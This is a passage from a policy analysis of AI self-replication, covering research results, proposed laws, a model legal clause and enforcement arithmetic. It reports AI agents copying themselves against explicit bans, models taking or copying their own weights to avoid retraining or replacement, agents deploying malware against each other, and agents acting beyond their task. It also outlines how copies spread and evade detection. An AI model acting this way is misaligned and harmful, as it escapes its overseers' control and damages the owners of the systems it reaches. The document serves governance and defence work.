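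A smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, did complete such a chain. It started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, from a single prompt and with no further human help. This shows that a chain is possible outside a single laboratory machine, but one demonstration doesn't give a success rate. The researchers had also prepared the servers and arranged for each copy to find the next one.

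None of the targets had defenders, intrusion detection or the other protections of a well-run company network. The targets also stored login details in places where real web applications rarely keep them. Air and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and argue that their main contribution concerns what happens after the break-in.

### Anthropic's results of October 2026

Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, tested newer models and cheaper hardware. In their simplified tests, GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. The researchers estimated that these small models would catch up by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

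*Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese-language report on the study from 华尔街见闻, describes a test in which GLM-5.2 had to spread a model through an isolated network of eight machines. It reached all eight in four of five runs and seven in the other. When earlier copies left notes about the problems they had solved, the success rate for getting the model running rose from 45% to as much as 84%. This resembles self-improvement, though the weights didn't change.

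But it spread a different model, with 8 billion parameters. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports the objection that the experiments did not show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere. The critics are right on a strict definition. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the tests also left out some security steps. Still, getting a model to run on unfamiliar hardware was a serious obstacle for earlier systems, and in another of the tests a model with only 9 billion parameters managed it on eight of nine hardware types. The study is good evidence that this obstacle is disappearing, but weaker evidence that small models are months away from spreading by themselves.

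### Would an AI system copy itself without instructions?

A system that can copy itself may never try to. Most experiments so far have measured ability, because the researchers told the systems to copy themselves. To measure inclination, researchers need to put a system in a situation where copying itself would be useful but nobody has asked it to.

Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models. In one setting, an agent ran an online service and had to keep its response time below 50 milliseconds as demand rose. The natural solution was to start more copies of itself, although the instructions didn't mention doing so. Each model had ten attempts, and the researchers recorded whether it started more copies than the task needed. They concluded that more than half of the agents had a pronounced tendency to replicate uncontrollably.

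Two extra copies were enough to fix the overload. Claude Sonnet 4 started exactly two each time, 20 in all, while Qwen2.5-72B started 66. Starting too many copies is wasteful, but it may only mean that a model is bad at estimating how many are needed. It doesn't show that the model has a goal of spreading or surviving.

In a variation of the experiment, the researchers forbade the agents to use extra resources, which conflicted with the instruction to keep the service fast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then started no copies, and o4-mini started copies in two attempts out of ten, down from nine. Claude Sonnet 4 still started copies in all ten, although it had a perfect score for not overusing them. For a rule about unauthorised copying, ignoring the ban matters more than the number of copies.

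Pan and colleagues asked an agent to "maintain the system's persistent operation" during an upgrade. The agent read a file saying that a new version would replace it and that the old one would shut down permanently, then copied itself to another machine. They describe this as happening without explicit instructions, but copying itself was a reasonable reading of their request, so this is weak evidence of a desire to survive.

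Other studies produced stronger reactions under special conditions. Air and colleagues cite one in which Claude 3 Opus tried to take its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%. In another study, models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after reading that they would be replaced.

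AISI had seen no spontaneous attempt at self-replication by December 2025. Later evidence about AI agents' general behaviour is less reassuring. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three Claude agents had to convert the same program into different programming languages. These goals conflicted, and the agents used self-replicating malware against one another. The malware was an ordinary malicious program that did not copy Claude.

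In 2026 AISI also disclosed that agents in one of its own security tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Like the agents that broke into Hugging Face, they went far beyond what anyone had asked of them. If an agent will break into a computer to finish its task, it might also copy itself when that would help. The more likely danger is therefore an agent that replicates to achieve some ordinary goal, or because a person told it to, rather than out of a survival instinct.

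### From test networks to the internet

A population of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before someone shuts it down. That average is the number of suitable machines a copy finds multiplied by its success rate on each. At the 6% success rate in the third step of Palisade's chain, each copy would have to find at least 17 suitable machines for the population to grow. At Qwen3.6-27B's rate of 33%, it would have to find at least four.

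Suitable machines are scarce because they must be reachable, poorly protected and equipped with a powerful GPU. Air and colleagues gave their agents the addresses of such servers, and say that finding them is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Time may be less of a problem, because one copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to figures the paper cites.

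A copy's size could lead to its being detected sooner. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, and experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that moving that much data through a monitored network would look suspicious. Air and colleagues reply that companies running AI models move such files all the time. That is a fair point about AI companies, which also have the most suitable hardware, but a hospital or law firm would have more reason to notice the transfer.

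AI systems would have many more targets if they could copy themselves onto smaller machines. Zhou and Freeman's team split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android television boxes that cost $55 each. 华尔街见闻 reports that the researchers set this up themselves and that the boxes together produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a 500-token plan takes about 21 minutes. Zhou and Freeman expect that a system spreading this way might take days to double its number of copies, but would be hard to shut down because it would have no central computer to switch off.

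## Writing and enforcing a limit on self-replication

No law now in force seems to forbid AI systems from copying themselves. The EU AI Act's *Recital 110*, as published by the European Commission, lists models "making copies of themselves" among possible risks, but a recital explains the reasons for a law and imposes no duty. In the United States, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed one enacted federal AI statute in early August, and it concerns intimate images published without consent. A drafter therefore has to start from scientists' declarations, a voluntary European code and American bills that Congress hasn't passed.

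### The red-line statements

The best-known wording comes from the scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* would bar any AI system from being "able to copy or improve itself" without explicit human "approval and assistance". This wording suits a declaration but would cause two problems in a statute. The word "able" would ban an ability that some models anyone can download already have. Requiring "assistance" as well as approval would forbid copying that a person has approved and left the agent to carry out, such as starting extra servers for a busy shop. The World Economic Forum (2025) avoids both problems by referring to "unauthorized self-replication", although a drafter still has to decide who can authorise it.

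The Beijing scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials on the second day of the meeting. The officials were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. At a later meeting in Venice, the group turned to enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would make developers demonstrate to their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross the red lines. Countries could then restrict market access for those that don't meet global standards.

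The open letter described in *Global call for AI red lines* urged governments in 2025 to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, with an independent organisation to implement them. That deadline is now less than a month away. The letter suggests a ban on autonomous replication as one possibility but doesn't insist on any particular line, which probably made it easier to sign. Specific lines are harder to agree on. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), on discussions held in Athens, includes loss of control among seven areas for red lines but notes that not every participant supported the specific lines it lists.

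### The EU's code for general-purpose AI

The EU's provisions, in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), are much more detailed. The chapter covers the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure them. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers to evaluate these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

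A company that signs the code must assess the risk of losing control of its model, and the code lists self-replication as a possible source of that risk. The company must also keep an internal register of every device that stores unreleased weights, set alerts for copying to devices it doesn't manage, and run models in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can reach. The code classes a model that takes its own weights as an insider threat, along with disgruntled employees and industrial spies.

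If a model's weights get out in a serious breach, the company must send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that official guidelines treat such "self-exfiltration" as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach.

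None of this forbids replication. A developer that finds its model can copy itself may still release the model if the developer judges the risk acceptable under criteria it wrote. The code also defines self-exfiltration as a model accessing or transferring weights from "secure storage", which doesn't fit an open-weight model that copies a file anyone can download. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the code's security commitments no longer apply to that model.

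### Two American proposals

The AI Kill Switch Act deals mainly with what happens after a company loses control of a system. Under the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, a company would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to do any of these things. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations.

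Such an order would do little about a copy that has already escaped. The company can switch off its own servers, but that wouldn't stop a copy running on a hacked computer abroad. The bill is more useful before a copy escapes, because a system's unauthorised access to its own weights would count as a loss of control. Even then, the definition covers only systems pursuing a goal that their developer or operator didn't intend. It might not apply if a criminal tells an open-weight model to spread, because the model would be doing what its operator wants.

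The bill also covers only companies that offer their systems through a hosted service or something similar, which may leave out a developer that only publishes weights. The department could correct this when it revises the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days and then every year, considering how companies make their weights available. Broadband Breakfast reports that Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wants the bill passed before this Congress ends.

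Representative Ro Khanna of California plans a much broader bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a summary that Khanna shared with CNBC in September, before any of the bill's text was public. The bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. A new federal agency would license the training and use of advanced models and place independent auditors inside the companies. Employees who disabled safeguards or kill switches would face criminal penalties.

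The summary mentions controls to stop models escaping and roaming the internet, but the ban itself is on self-improvement, so it might not cover an agent that only copies itself. The bill also needs a new agency and a licensing system, so it isn't a near-term measure, although legislators could take out the controls on escape and pass them separately. The bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides is narrower, but it would only track AI self-improvement, so it wouldn't limit self-replication.

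### Duties that people can carry out

A court can't fine a program, so a rule that "AI systems must not copy themselves" has to be written as duties for the people who build and run them.

| Duty | Who must comply | What an inspector can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to build or instruct a system that replicates without authorisation | Everyone | Instructions, code and logs, usually after the event | Copying that nobody asked for |
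| Test for the ability before release | Developers | Test records, and repeat tests | Models already released; systems that behave differently under test |
| Secure the weights | Developers that keep their weights private | Register of devices, alerts, access logs | Open-weight models |
| Report incidents | Developers and deployers | Whether reports match later findings | Incidents that nobody notices |
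| Know customers and shut down unauthorised copies | Cloud providers | Identity records and response times | Hacked office computers and home devices |

A ban on building AI systems to replicate themselves, or instructing them to do so, is the easiest limit to write. It would cover someone who releases an AI worm on purpose, but not a company whose agent copies itself to finish an ordinary task, so the law also needs to require reasonable precautions. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, already stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, according to the website Humanoid Liability.

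**Testing before release** gives an agency early warning, but the results are hard to interpret. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites the UK AI Security Institute's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. It also describes Righetti's argument that a model which can't do something dangerous in a test is probably safe in that respect, while one which can isn't necessarily dangerous in practice. But failing a test is evidence of safety only if the model performs as well as it can. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) warns that an agent may recognise a test and behave harmlessly until it is in the real world.

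The EU code reduces this problem by requiring tests designed to bring out a model's full ability and giving testers access to the version with the fewest safeguards. It suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Since some open models can already replicate in a laboratory, a rule against releasing any model with this ability would ban many advanced models. A better rule would require stricter security and monitoring for models that show the ability in tests.

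Osogami would rely less on tests and instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. Regulators would allow longer sequences only after slightly shorter ones had proved very low-risk. A short limit would interrupt an agent copying itself from server to server, but also every agent doing a day of legitimate programming. Companies would therefore press for limits too long to prevent much self-replication.

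**Securing the weights** is the most practical duty for developers of closed models, because an inspector can check compliance by comparing the register of devices with the company's network and by copying a dummy file to an unregistered machine to see whether the alert goes off. **Reporting** takes less work and helps the agency decide where to look, but it depends on somebody at the company noticing an incident.

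**Cloud providers** can help enforce the limit because a capable model needs powerful chips. Scholefield and colleagues cite the argument that computing power is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", since it is physical and comes from a concentrated supply chain. A provider could check who is renting many chips, as a bank checks who is opening an account. An AI system trying to rent a server under a false name would then have to pass an identity check, which every model failed to do in AISI's early replication tests. Newer models may do better, so the check should require more than a photograph of an ID card.

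Identity checks don't help when a copy takes over a genuine customer's server. The provider usually can't recognise the copy, because thousands of customers run the same open-weight models legally, so it would have to act on a report from the customer, the developer or another victim. A law could require large providers to have someone available day and night to receive reports, and to isolate a machine within a few hours if the evidence is credible. Isolating it means cutting its network connection while keeping the disk, so that investigators can examine the copy and a wrongly accused customer loses no data. The provider should also have to tell the customer at once and hear any objection quickly, because a company could otherwise use a false report to take a competitor's website offline.

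An agency with staff to enforce only two of these duties should choose the security of weights and the duties on cloud providers. They complement each other because securing weights protects closed models at the source, while the cloud duties also cover copies of open models.

### A model clause

The following paragraph combines the ban, the duty to take precautions and the duty to report. An agency would set out the details of testing and of cloud providers' duties in its rules.

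> A person who develops, deploys or operates an AI system must not instruct it to replicate without authorisation, and must take reasonable steps to prevent it from doing so. A system replicates if, without a person carrying out the steps, it sets up a working copy of itself, or another AI system that can replicate, on another machine, and the copy can run after the original stops. Replication is authorised only if the person responsible for the system and the person entitled to control the machine have both approved it beforehand and recorded how many copies may run, where, and until when. Anyone who learns that a system under their control has replicated without authorisation must stop every copy they can and notify the agency within 24 hours. A researcher may let a system replicate without authorisation inside a closed network if everyone who controls a machine on it has consented, no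 machine on it can reach an outside network, and a named person can switch off every machine. In that case the duty to notify applies only if a copy leaves the network. It is no defence that the system acted autonomously.

Suppose an online shop lets an agent manage its own service during a December sale. The manager records that up to 20 copies may run on one cloud company's servers until 31 December, and the cloud company gives its approval in the rental contract. On the busiest day the agent starts 14 copies. This is lawful, and the shop needed only one record for the whole month.

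If the agent starts a twenty-first copy, an instruction telling it not to probably wouldn't count as a reasonable step by the shop, because some agents have ignored such instructions in tests. A quota on the shop's cloud account would have prevented the extra copy, so the clause gives the shop a reason to set one. The clause also requires too much reporting. One extra copy in the shop's own account, stopped within minutes, doesn't warrant a report to the government, and thousands of such reports could hide a serious one. The agency should be able to exempt copies that never leave the operator's own account.

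Suppose a university team wants to test whether agents copy themselves without permission. The exemption allows the team to connect eight computers only to one another, forbid the agent to copy itself, and observe whether it does so anyway. Without the exemption, the experiment would break the law if the agent copied itself.

If a technician has left one of the computers connected to the campus network and the agent reaches the payroll server, the exemption doesn't apply and the team has 24 hours to report. The agency would then ask whether the team had taken reasonable steps to check the connections. This condition is deliberately stricter than the Kill Switch Act's exemption for "other structured testing", because OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a test that was meant to be contained.

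Nobody could use the exemption for an experiment on the open internet, but that drawback seems acceptable. Palisade's demonstration, in which a model copied itself between servers in four countries, would have to qualify as authorised replication, with consent for each server and a limit on the number of copies.

### Why imperfect enforcement can be enough

No agency will find every copy, but it may not have to. Suppose each copy makes r new copies a day, and defenders remove a share d of the existing copies each day. The number of copies is then multiplied by 1 + r − d daily. If there are N₀ copies at the start, the number after t days is

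N = N₀ × (1 + r − d)^t

The table starts with a single copy and assumes that r is 0.5, so two copies together make one new copy a day.

| Share removed each day (d) | Daily multiplier | Copies after 30 days | Days to reach 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | about 192,000 | 23 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | about 237 | 51 |
| 0.4 | 1.1 | about 17 | 97 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 | Never |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.04 | Never |

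If the last row started with 1,000 copies, about 42 would be left after 30 days. The population shrinks whenever d is greater than r, so it shrinks here even though defenders miss 40% of the copies each day. Weaker enforcement still slows growth. If defenders remove 30% of the copies each day, the population keeps growing, but after a month it is about 800 times smaller than it would have been with no removals.

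Defenders can also reduce r by fixing the weaknesses that copies use to break in or by making servers harder to rent under a false name. Cutting r from 0.5 to 0.2 while the removal rate d stays at 0.3 gives a multiplier of 0.9, the same as doubling d to 0.6 while r stays at 0.5.

The model is also useful for choosing a reporting deadline. If nobody removes any copies until the report arrives, one copy becomes about eight in the five days the EU code allows, and about 438 in the 15 days the Kill Switch Act would allow. A 24-hour deadline is much safer, and a first report made that quickly need only include what has happened and whom to call.

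These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured r or d outside a laboratory. Present-day security would remove far less than half the copies each day. If companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, as Palisade's paper reports, and remove the copy at once, they remove only about 7% a day. A population that doubled every four days would grow much faster than companies removed copies. The calculation supports a limit on replication only if cloud providers and network owners become much faster at finding and removing copies.

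The model leaves out several things that could change the result in either direction:

- Suitable machines are scarce, so growth would slow as copies used them up.
- Some copies would hide better than others. Defenders would remove the easy ones first, and d would then fall.
- Copies could share what they learn, which would raise r, while defenders could share a fix, which would lower it.
- A single copy might by chance disappear on its first day, or a criminal might release a new one every week.
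- A shrinking population can still do serious damage, because one copy inside a hospital's network may be enough.

### Objections to a replication limit

Breaking into a computer is already a crime in most countries, and existing law largely covers people who deliberately send an AI system to break into other people's machines. But computer-crime laws generally require someone to have intended the break-in or known about it, and when an agent acts on its own there may be no such person. An agent that rents a server with its owner's money and installs itself there may not have broken into anything. Criminal law also doesn't require a developer to register its weights or a cloud provider to answer an emergency call at night. A new law would be useful mainly for these preventive duties, and a legislator who wanted only a ban on self-replication could reasonably do without one.

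Nobody can recall open-weight models, and some of them can already replicate. But a model file does nothing until someone runs it, so the agency can enforce a limit on replication through the machines that run these models. This will work less well if small models learn to spread through cheap home devices, as Zhou and Freeman expect, because no cloud provider could then cut them off. Internet providers and device makers would have to block infected devices and send out security updates. A drafter could prepare for this by letting the agency extend the limit's enforcement duties to those companies without a new law.

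Copies can also cross borders in minutes, and a country that does nothing about them has a bigger effect than its size suggests. Suppose that a fifth of suitable machines are in lax countries that remove 10% of copies a day, the rest are in strict countries that remove 60%, and each copy places its new copies on machines at random. With r at 0.5, the total number of copies would eventually grow by about 12% a day. About 45% of copies would end up in the lax countries, where they survive longest, and would keep spreading abroad from there. Enforcement in the strict countries would slow growth a great deal, from the 40% a day expected if every country were lax, but would not stop it.

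Scholefield and colleagues report that many researchers favour international agreements, partly because checking compliance will probably require cooperation along the global chip supply chain. Governments may distrust a system run from Washington. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), they have become wary of American control over models used around the world, and the Secretary of State asked US diplomats to counter talk of a "kill switch".

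An agreement to remove unauthorised copies would be easier to accept, since each country would act only on machines in its own territory. It could also be part of a larger deal. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a deal with China that would require safety tests before release and limit how fast AI automates AI research. A government that promised to remove rogue copies would give up very little by comparison, because no government benefits when software it doesn't control spreads through its networks.

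Verification is the hardest problem. An inspector can't prove that no hidden copy exists, and an AI system may behave well only while someone is testing it. The agency can still check what people do, including whether a developer's register matches its devices, whether agents run under quotas and whether test networks are closed. It can also measure how quickly defenders respond. For example, inspectors could rent a server, install a harmless program that imitates an unauthorised copy, report it to the cloud provider from an unfamiliar address and time how long the provider takes to isolate it. Repeating this with a hundred servers a year would give a first real estimate of how fast providers isolate reported copies. Leaving some unreported would show how many the providers find by themselves.

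## How the three measures compare with comprehensive AI laws

The three narrow measures have little to do with how a company trains a model, tests it and decides to release it. A developer could label all its output, register its agents, keep count of every copy, and still train a model that helps a terrorist design a pathogen. Comprehensive laws try to cover training, testing and release too, but they usually take longer to put in place, and the ones in force cover less than one might expect.

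### The main alternatives

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) regulates AI mostly by its use. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring. It also has disclosure rules in Article 50 and separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024. Under its original calendar, its parts would start to apply in four steps, from February 2025 to August 2027.

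In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI. The rules for uses such as hiring will now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of sixteen months, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, a delay of a year. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A recruitment tool that goes on sale to private firms in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years.

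The same amendment gave the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, enforcement powers over many products that developers build on their own models. The office can inspect premises and order a company to explain its system. If the company refuses, the office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

California, New York and Illinois regulate only the few companies that train the most capable, or "frontier", models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these companies to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act has similar rules from January 2027 but requires reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state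 law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Congress has several broader proposals. A 269-page House draft, the Great American AI Act, would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes another House bill that could become the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want to impose a duty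 of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, and that their draft would also override state laws.

The most drastic proposal comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. As summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and review procedures in place. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands.

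The definition is too unclear for a crime with a 20-year sentence. It covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, this may include models already on sale, which outperform most people at mathematics, programming and a good deal of office work, though the sponsors presumably mean something stronger. The pause is better designed than it looks, at least as an incentive. Slow preparation by officials postponed companies' duties in the EU, but under this bill it would prolong the pause, so companies would want the agency to open quickly.

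Britain prefers to start with an international agreement. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that a British AI bill should come later, although a parliamentary committee had asked for one in September. Each country would still have to legislate before the compact could bind companies, so this is probably the slowest route to an enforceable duty, though it might be the only one that reaches developers everywhere.

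### How long each has taken

The table counts from the first official proposal to the day the rule applied, or will apply.

| Rule | Proposed | Applies from | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export control on two Anthropic models | 12 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | Hours |
| India's synthetic media rules | October 2025 | February 2026 | 4 months |
| China's labelling measures | September 2024 | September 2025 | 12 months |
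| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| EU ban on AI systems that make intimate fakes | November 2025, as part of a wider package | December 2026 | 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| California AI Transparency Act | January 2024 | August 2026 | 30 months |
| EU AI Act: first bans | April 2021 | February 2025 | 45 months |
| EU AI Act: Article 50 | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 months |
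| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 months |
| EU AI Act: AI in products | April 2021 | August 2028 | 87 months |

Narrow rules are generally faster, but there are exceptions. California took two and a half years to bring a labelling law into force, partly because legislators postponed it by seven months, but only one year to do the same for SB 53, its law on frontier developers. That comparison slightly favours SB 53, because it followed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Counting from SB 1047's introduction, SB 53 took about 23 months, still less than the labelling law.

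The type of instrument seems to affect how quickly a rule takes effect at least as much as the rule's breadth does. India and China acted quickly through ministries and regulators that already had the authority. Timing also depends on whether a rule relies on things that don't exist yet. The European Parliament and Council blame the delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules on late technical standards and on countries that hadn't set up their supervisors and testing bodies. The Act's first bans, which needed no standards, applied on time.

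The ban on intimate fakes is the most useful row for a drafter. The EU added it to an existing law through a package that went from proposal to publication in eight months, according to White & Case. Once a comprehensive law exists, legislators can attach a narrow rule to it and use its existing supervisors and penalties. Choosing between narrow and comprehensive law is therefore partly a matter of deciding which to pass first.

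The table has a large bias because it lists only rules that have taken effect or have a date for doing so. It leaves out Estonia's agent code, the AI AGENT Act and the Kill Switch Act, which are all narrower than the EU AI Act but have not become law.

### The quick routes and what went wrong with them

A government that doesn't want to wait for a new law can use its existing powers, ask companies for voluntary agreements, set conditions on what it buys, or write detailed rules under an older law. The United States tried the first two in June 2026, within ten days of each other.

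On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in the relevant section authorises compulsory licensing.

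On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most powerful models. The company couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the department probably relied on its export regulations. These let it send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to a model.

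No statute could have matched that speed. But the legal basis was shaky, because the weights never leave the developer's servers when someone uses a model over the internet, so that use may not be an export. According to Harvard Law Review's blog, nothing in the statute or the regulations establishes that access counts as an export. Rozenshtein adds that export controls have not traditionally covered foreign customers of online software, which is why the House passed a bill in January to extend them.

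The facts were also disputed. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find. Nobody had published a standard for deciding who was right. The order also shut out Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom might have repaired the safeguards.

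The control did little to restrain competitors. Lawfare reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised access without borders. Z.ai can't have built the model in a day, so the American order didn't cause the release, but it probably helped Z.ai market the model. According to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had relaxed the controls, and the company restored Fable 5 worldwide.

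The episode changed what "voluntary" meant. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request, and officials approved the wider launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both call the result a licensing regime in practice, though the two think tanks have very different politics. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but didn't publish it, and in mid-October Conner (2026) was still asking which models it covered in *The Many Open Questions*.

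Just Security, an online law journal, argued that courts would quickly stop any compulsory licensing without a basis in statute. That seems right, but only if a company sues. If a developer agrees to a "request" because it fears an export letter, there is no case for a court to decide, so the informal system may last longer than an unlawful regulation would.

Setting procurement conditions takes longer than sending a letter but has a firmer legal basis. Without passing any law, a government could refuse to buy chatbots that pose as people or agents that carry no identifier. These conditions would bind only companies that want the contract. An administration can also use contracts to punish companies. The Defense Department has been fighting in court since February to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", an attempt Rozenshtein calls legally dubious.

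Delegated rules are the most orderly quick route, but legislators must first grant the power to make them. The AI Act lets the European Commission change certain details, and a change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by three more. American agencies have less room to make such rules. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. If an agency stretched an old statute to cover self-replication, the court challenges might take longer than passing a new statute.

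Of the three narrow measures, labelling can make the most use of existing powers, because consumer-protection agencies already police misleading statements. No comparable power would require an agent's operator to join a register.

### What the rules cost

Cost estimates for comprehensive AI laws are old and rough. In 2021 the European Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act put the cost of compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The total is 5% to 9% of the system's value. A supporting study estimated that a company with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. A start-up with one product can't spread that cost over dozens of systems as a large bank can.

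The actual burden seems to have exceeded the estimates. The European Parliament and Council now say that the delays produced a burden "heavier than expected", and they have extended a simplified version of the quality management rules to all small and medium-sized companies. The 2021 assessment put government staffing needs at 1 to 25 full-time staff per member state, or 27 to 675 across the EU.

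There seem to be no official cost estimates for an agent register or a replication limit, but the staff time can be roughly calculated. At two minutes a post, an inspector would need 31 hours to classify the roughly 930 posts in the platform check. At one day per product, an official would need about three months to check the 67 products in the AI Agent Index. A cloud provider that must answer reports of unauthorised copies day and night would need about five people to staff one desk for all 168 hours of the week. These costs are small for a government or a large company. The larger burden of a narrow rule is likely to come from its mistakes, such as a wrongly revoked agent or a customer's server that goes offline because of a false report.

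The government needed almost no resources to send the export letter, but Anthropic and its customers went more than two weeks without the models as a result. A measure this easy for the regulator calls for caution, because an official who bears none of the burden has little reason to check the facts first.

### What experts favoured in 2024

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to judge 27 measures against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information ranked highest, with 70% to 91% agreeing that it would be effective, depending on the risk. Agreement was 70% to 86% for pre-release risk assessments and 62% to 87% for pre-release outside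 audits.

The researchers singled out eight measures, none of which is a label or a register. The closest to a replication limit is a set of "intolerable risk thresholds". An outside body would set the thresholds, and development or deployment would stop if a model crossed one. Between 51% and 78% thought the thresholds would work. The state laws have since included incident reports, whistleblower protection and audits.

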